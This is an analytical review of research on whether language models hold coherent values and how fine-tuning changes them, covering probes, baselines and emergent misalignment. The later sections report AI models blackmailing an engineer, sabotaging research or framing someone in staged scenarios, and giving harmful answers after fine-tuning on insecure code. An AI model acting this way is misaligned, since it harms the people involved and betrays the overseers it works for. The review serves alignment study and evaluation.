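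Later work is divided. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) takes the coherent preferences as established and applies the method to teaching. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the weights hold a core of values, while the context and the model's reasoning shift what it expresses. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that a value's resistance depends on how it is challenged. Models defended self-direction when a prompt criticised it, but gave it lower priority under pressure. If models do have a core of values, describing how firmly they hold each one would therefore take more than one number.

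### Strengthening an outcome step by step

A utility function can fit a model's choices and still fail to predict its choices in new cases. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying the property that makes the outcome desirable. Models then made 20 forced choices between each version and each of 30 fixed statements. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement.

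The main measure pairs each ladder with each outside statement and gives the share of pairs in which the ladder's win rate never falls from one step to the next. This share averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time. They could therefore recognise which version was better, but their choices against outside statements often didn't reflect the difference.

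Consistency didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised all three scores by 17 to 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Consistency also varied by topic, averaging 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species in models without reasoning.

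Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. That seems right, but the three valueless choosers show that the score is hard to interpret:

- Coin flips would pass in about 0.2% of cases.
- Fixed random scores would pass in about 30%, because a ladder that wins all seven comparisons or none of them never shows a drop.
- A chooser that always answers A would pass every time, with a constant win rate of 50%.

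Flat curves therefore score well on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without such a trend.

The opposite problem affects GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study, which scored 10.1%. The researchers read its preferences from exact probabilities, where ties almost never occur and the slightest dip counts as a failure. Yet 87.4% of its curves had a reliable upward trend, one of the highest figures, so the low score is weak evidence that a model lacks coherent preferences before fine-tuning.

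In a less strict test in the same study, the researchers used the version's position on the ladder to predict models' choices on new pairs. The area under the curve was 0.92, compared with 0.66 when they shuffled the positions. Models respond to the improvements, as defenders of emergent values would expect, but not consistently enough to rank every step in the right order.

### Utilities and moral concepts in activations

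Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the utilities fitted to its choices. The probes were more accurate in deeper layers and larger models, and in the largest models they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

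Comparing small and large models is a poor substitute for an untrained baseline here, because each probe had to predict its own model's preferences. Small models choose less consistently, so their probes had noisier targets and would have scored lower even if the activations were equally informative. A probe may also be able to predict much of an outcome's utility from its wording. It can learn that outcomes containing "devastation" rank low, and even an untrained network's activations carry information about which words are in the input.

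Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on the open model OLMo-2 1B at checkpoints from step 0, when the network was untrained, through step 36,000. The probes classified sentences as moral or neutral, using pairs that differed in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In addition to the step-0 baseline, the study used a classifier that received only the words in each sentence, without their order.

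In a harder set of 200 pairs, both sentences in each pair had the same main verb. For example, someone lied to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. The words alone were much less helpful here. In a further test, the probe was trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of their distinguishing words.

| Test | Words alone | Step 0 | Step 5,000 or earlier | Step 36,000 |
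|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word swapped | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Same verb | 0.63 | Below 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Same verb, new type of sentence | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

On the first test, training closed 89% of the gap between the step-0 score and a perfect one, but only about two-thirds of the gap between the words-alone score and a perfect one. The untrained network scored surprisingly far below the words-alone classifier, given that both received the same words. The probe may partly explain this. It trained on activations averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, with the same settings at every checkpoint. As with the random DINOv3, such settings put small activations at a disadvantage, so the step-0 score of 0.59 may understate how much information an untrained language model passes along.

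The last row is better evidence of learning. In the fully trained model, the score on new types of sentence reached 0.848, against 0.598 for words alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model works out moral meaning from context. But the score could also reflect the tone of individual words. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" have a pleasant tone, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" an unpleasant one. Trained embeddings could carry that tone to new words, which neither random embeddings nor a list of words can do. Tone can't explain every pair, since giving bread to a "hungry" stranger counts as moral and to a "wealthy" one as immoral. Keeping the trained embeddings and re-randomising the layers above them would show how much of the score tone accounts for.

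### Why early saturation is a problem

Accuracy on the one-word test reached 0.94 after 4,000 steps and barely changed over the remaining 32,000. After that point, it can no longer distinguish a model that has just learned the vocabulary from one with a much richer grasp of morality. Accuracy also didn't reflect differences in training data. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned separate copies of an early checkpoint on fables, statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and Darwin's writings, and all three reached an accuracy of 0.74–0.75.

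Accuracy generally rose earlier in training on tests where the words alone better predicted the answer. It passed 0.70 after 1,000 steps on the moral test, where words alone scored 0.86, after 2,000 steps on a sentiment test, where they scored 0.80, and after 5,000 steps on the same-verb pairs. The early rise on the moral test is therefore mostly evidence that the model has learned vocabulary, rather than that it learns morality in its first thousand steps.

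Reblitz-Richardson's alternative measure, fragility, is the amount of random noise in the activations that makes a probe fail. Unlike accuracy, this amount kept changing after step 4,000, falling from 18.3 to 4.7. Most of that change came from the size of the activations. When each layer was rescaled to the same size, the amount was almost constant, at 13.8 and 15.0. After rescaling, the copy fine-tuned on moral statements was still more fragile than the other two, but the difference was only just significant.

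The direction a probe learns may be more informative than its accuracy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained separate probes for six moral concepts, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and measured how closely their directions aligned. Before training (step 0), probe accuracy was 0.51 and the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.06. Similarity rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell slowly to 0.29. In the fully trained model it was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic.

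The moral concepts therefore share something that training produced, but the study didn't test whether it is morality or emotional tone. The six directions spread over five dimensions both at the step-0 checkpoint and at the end of training, so this spread isn't evidence that training produced a rich moral structure. Five is the maximum for this measure, and six random directions almost always reach it.

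### Representing a concept and holding a value

A model needs to represent cruelty to write a convincing villain, translate a court report or filter abusive messages. A probe that separates "betrayed" from "greeted" therefore doesn't show whether the model favours either. For a model to hold a value in even a minimal sense, the representation has to push its choices in a consistent direction. Researchers could test this by weakening the model's representation of harm. A model that values avoiding harm should then become more willing to choose harmful outcomes, while its other choices stay the same.

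Reblitz-Richardson reports one exploratory step towards this. Intervening on the activations of a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, barely changed its response to moral sentences at step 0 (0.01 on average) but changed it much more at the end of training (7.95). The effects were strongest in early layers, while the probes performed best in the middle layers. The experiment had no control for specificity, so any disturbance to the activations might have had a similar effect. It also measured a response to moral text rather than a choice between outcomes.

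The table lists which claims researchers have compared with an untrained network.

| Claim | Baselines used | Untrained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Large models have transitive preferences | Smaller models | No |
| Utilities survive rewording | Random utilities | No |
| Models value some outcomes as means to others | Unrealistic probabilities | No |
| Activations encode utilities | Smaller models | No |
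| Preferences respond to improved outcomes | Shuffled positions, one base model | No |
| Activations distinguish moral from neutral sentences | Words alone, step 0 | Yes |
| Moral probes transfer to new types of sentence | Words alone, step 0 | Yes |
| Six moral concepts share a direction | Non-moral concepts, step 0 | Yes |
| Interventions change the response to moral sentences | Step 0 | Yes, without a control for specificity |

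The claims about moral concepts have an untrained comparison, but the claims about preferences do not. This matters little for the content of preferences, since an untrained network could rank saving a life above a kayak only by luck, but it matters more for the utility probes. A fair test would give the 500 outcomes to several untrained copies of a model and train probes to predict the trained model's utilities from the copies' activations. Averaged word vectors could serve as a further baseline, as they did for emotions in stories. To test the choices themselves, researchers could read the untrained copies' exact probabilities for A and B with the outcomes in both orders, and count how many triples are cyclic.

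## The model before fine-tuning as the baseline

Untrained copies would be a fair test of utility probes, but they don't help much with testing claims about post-training, which developers use to make a model honest, cautious or kind. A randomly initialised language model can't hold a conversation, so the baseline for those claims has to be the same model just before the training in question.

### Setting up the comparison

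A base model continues text. Given only the question "How do you feel about being switched off?", it may write three more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire. Researchers therefore format the prompt as a dialogue, with "Human" before the question and "Assistant" before the space for the reply. The base model and the fine-tuned model should receive exactly the same characters. Many assistants use special marker tokens that appear only in post-training. A base model may have almost random embeddings for these, so using them can make it look worse at conversation than it is. Sample conversations in the prompt also help a base model answer, but the fine-tuned model should get them too, because polite samples produce polite replies.

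A comparison of before and after still credits the training data with too much. Fine-tuning on almost anything can change how long a model's answers are, what tone they have and how often it refuses. A control model, fine-tuned for equally long on unrelated data in the same format, measures that part of the change. If B is the score before fine-tuning, F the score after it and C the control model's score, then

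F − B = (C − B) + (F − C)

C − B is the effect of fine-tuning itself, and F − C is the effect of the content. Suppose a model agrees with users' false claims 40% of the time before fine-tuning (B). A copy fine-tuned on conversations about recipes does so 25% of the time (C), and a copy fine-tuned on honest conversations does so 10% of the time (F). The honest content then explains only half of the 30-point drop.

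### Emotion concepts before and after post-training

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They first had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". To get a direction in activation space for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

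They then gave both models the same questions in dialogue format and measured how closely the activations lined up with each direction at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two models' measurements correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones, so the base model's measurements account for about 69% and 45% of the variation in the post-trained model's (the squared correlations). Someone who had measured only the post-trained model could easily have credited post-training with a pattern that came largely from pretraining.

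Post-training raised the readings for brooding, reflective and gloomy, and lowered those for playful, exuberant and spiteful. The replies changed in the same direction. In response to extravagant praise, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

The changes on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with the changes on challenging ones. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as a consistent shift that doesn't depend on context. But a constant offset at the one colon where they measured the changes would also produce a high correlation, and training on any kind of dialogue might cause such an offset. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated conversations would show how much of the shift toward gloom is specific to Anthropic's training.

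Another uncertainty is that all the directions came from the post-trained model. Sofroniew and colleagues assume that each direction means the same thing in the base model, citing earlier evidence that representations stay stable through post-training. Deriving a second set of directions from the base model would test this assumption.

The study also compares a chat model's preferences with those of its base model, which *Utility Engineering* did not do. The researchers asked each model to choose between two activities, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and compared the scores it gave to the tokens "A" and "B". The two models' preferences correlated highly, except that the post-trained model consistently preferred misaligned and unsafe activities less. So pretraining seems to have produced most of the ranking, and post-training moved the harmful activities further down.

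This fits a post on the "persona selection model", in which Anthropic argues that developers don't have to work to instil human-like behaviour in an assistant because pretraining on human writing already provides it.

However, pretraining text also contains a lot about AI assistants. When the researchers asked about Anthropic withdrawing old models, the base model described itself as an assistant created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The question included Anthropic's name but not those adjectives, a standard summary of what the company trains Claude to be. The base model's pretraining text probably described earlier versions of Claude or similar assistants. Some of the resemblance between the two models may therefore come from the post-training of older assistants, passed on through text about them. A base model trained only on text from before such assistants existed would be a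 cleaner baseline.

### Probes that still work after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and suitable responses. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether instruction tuning changes how a model encodes information it has learned to withhold. They trained linear probes on three base models and applied them, unchanged, to the instruction-tuned versions. The models processed a neutral sentence that named a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person. The probes used the resulting activations to predict numerical estimates about that subject of the kind that the tuned models often decline to give.

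On many questions, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained directly on the tuned model. On others they did much worse, especially for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the directly trained probe also did badly, so there may have been little to transfer.

A probe's weights apply to particular activations, so a probe fitted to one network will not normally work on another that started from different random weights. If a probe fitted to the base model still works after instruction tuning, the tuned model must have kept much of the base model's encoding. If the encoded estimate is a stereotype about an occupation, pretraining produced the stereotype, and tuning mainly changed whether the model will state it.

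If a probe trained on the base model fails on the tuned model, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because tuning may have removed the information or only moved it to other directions. Distinguishing the two requires training a new probe on the tuned model. The comparison also doesn't show how much the base model's layers contributed to the probe's accuracy, since word associations alone can predict a lot about countries and famous people.

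### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some kinds of fine-tuning alter activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as loving cats or giving risky financial advice. Let h be the activations at one token before fine-tuning and h′ the activations at the same token afterwards. The method computes

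δ = average of (h′ − h)

at each of the first five token positions, over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. Both models process identical text, so whatever is specific to a passage mostly cancels out. What remains is a change that fine-tuning made regardless of the text.

These averages were easy to interpret. For the cat model, a tool that translates activations into words returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding δ to the same model's activations made it answer a request for a barista joke with something about cat coffee. A language model with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

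A cat direction that is active on unrelated web pages is poor evidence that the model values cats. The researchers suspect overfitting, because removing the trace made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though some models then learned the intended lesson less well.

This affects the choice of control model. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will probably carry a trace of finance wherever it is probed. Comparing it with a control fine-tuned on recipes would not remove that trace, so a probe for recklessness might respond to the topic. A control fine-tuned on cautious financial advice would share much of the topic without the recklessness.

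According to the study, narrowly fine-tuned models may also be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broad chat training. Claude's post-training data are far more varied than a set of conversations about cats, so the constant shift in its emotion readings need not have the same cause.

### Emergent misalignment and the length of answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while models fine-tuned on matched control data did not. This effect, called emergent misalignment, looks like a disposition that training instils unintentionally. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tested how robust the effect is.

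The researchers used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They fine-tuned the model on the risky answers, then on the safe ones, then on the risky ones again. A second run began and ended with safe answers. Throughout training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model judge the replies.

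The model became misaligned, as in earlier work. Misalignment then fell sharply after training on only 40 safe examples, and another round of training on risky advice did not bring it back. A small amount of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resistant to it.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. The difference in length was enough to produce a false result even though the two datasets shared their questions, topic and format.

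Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their results support this for realignment and for a proposed warning sign inside the model, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. Earlier work had linked this turn to the onset of misalignment, but here such turns didn't coincide with changes in behaviour. The results cast less doubt on emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced and which returned once the lengths matched. They tested only one model, mainly on financial advice.

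### Training that changed behaviour elsewhere

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that post-training can instil a disposition, because they trained so many comparison models. They began with a known failure of Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in an average of 22% of runs in staged scenarios. In these scenarios, the model has a goal and comes across an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

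| Further fine-tuning data | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, first-draft answers | 19% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, revised answers | About 1% |

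The last two rows come close to the ideal control. In both, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas. The only planned difference was that Claude had revised the answers in the final row to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. With B = 22, C = 19 and F = 1, the total change is −21 points. Training on advice accounts for 3 of those points, and the revision for the other 18. Training on the revised advice also took only about 3 million tokens to reach a rate that required 85 million tokens of look-alike scenarios.

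Models that score about 1% can still have learned different things. Kutasov and colleagues ran automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour in situations unlike the scenarios. Training on look-alike scenarios nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the scenarios themselves but did not reduce it in the audits. The model trained on revised advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit. Released models differed in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on look-alike scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

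Another experiment started from a base model. Some copies were first trained on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, none aimed at blackmail. All copies then got the same generic conversation training. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks about harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect such methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

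They think the original failure came from pretraining. Sonnet 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so in unfamiliar scenarios where it acted on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from stories about how AIs behave. In one of their tests, which needed no retraining, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Safety training had therefore made some of the good behaviour depend on the model playing the character called Claude.

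In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise fine-tuning methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits over several turns of conversation and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers measured the share of the available gain that each method achieved, using the model before this fine-tuning as the baseline instead of an untrained network. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

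In December 2026, the same company published a more pessimistic view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But it was published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, by a team that investigates misbehaviour in newer models.

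The two positions are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on look-alike scenarios. They differ mainly in emphasis, over how often developers manage to train in a way that generalises. Either way, an improvement over the base model in the trained situations isn't enough to show that training instilled a general value.

### How many attempts to allow

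The result of a base-model comparison can also depend on how many attempts each model gets. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics by rewarding correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small, but lower when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model could already reach.

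If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its probability of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its trained version has a 90% chance on six problems out of ten and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
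| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training made this model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve. A researcher who reported only one row could make either claim, depending on the row.

Later studies disputed how general the finding is. Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported gains on problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model with many attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

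Their objection amounts to asking for another baseline, random guessing. Answers in AIME, an American competition often used to test such models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing gets 0.1% of the problems right with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it produces at least one correct answer on about 64% of them. A high pass@1,024 is therefore weak evidence of reasoning on such a test.

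Claims about values concern dispositions, which depend on how often a behaviour occurs. A model that gives one honest answer in a thousand attempts isn't honest, although one correct proof in a thousand would suggest that it can sometimes find the proof. If fine-tuning raises the rate of honest answers from 5% to 95%, it has instilled a disposition, even if the base model could already produce every one of those answers.

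In a single run, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time is much safer than one that misbehaves 22% of the time, but over 500 independent runs it still has a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once. A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out rare failures either, since a model with a true failure rate of 3% will complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in 20.
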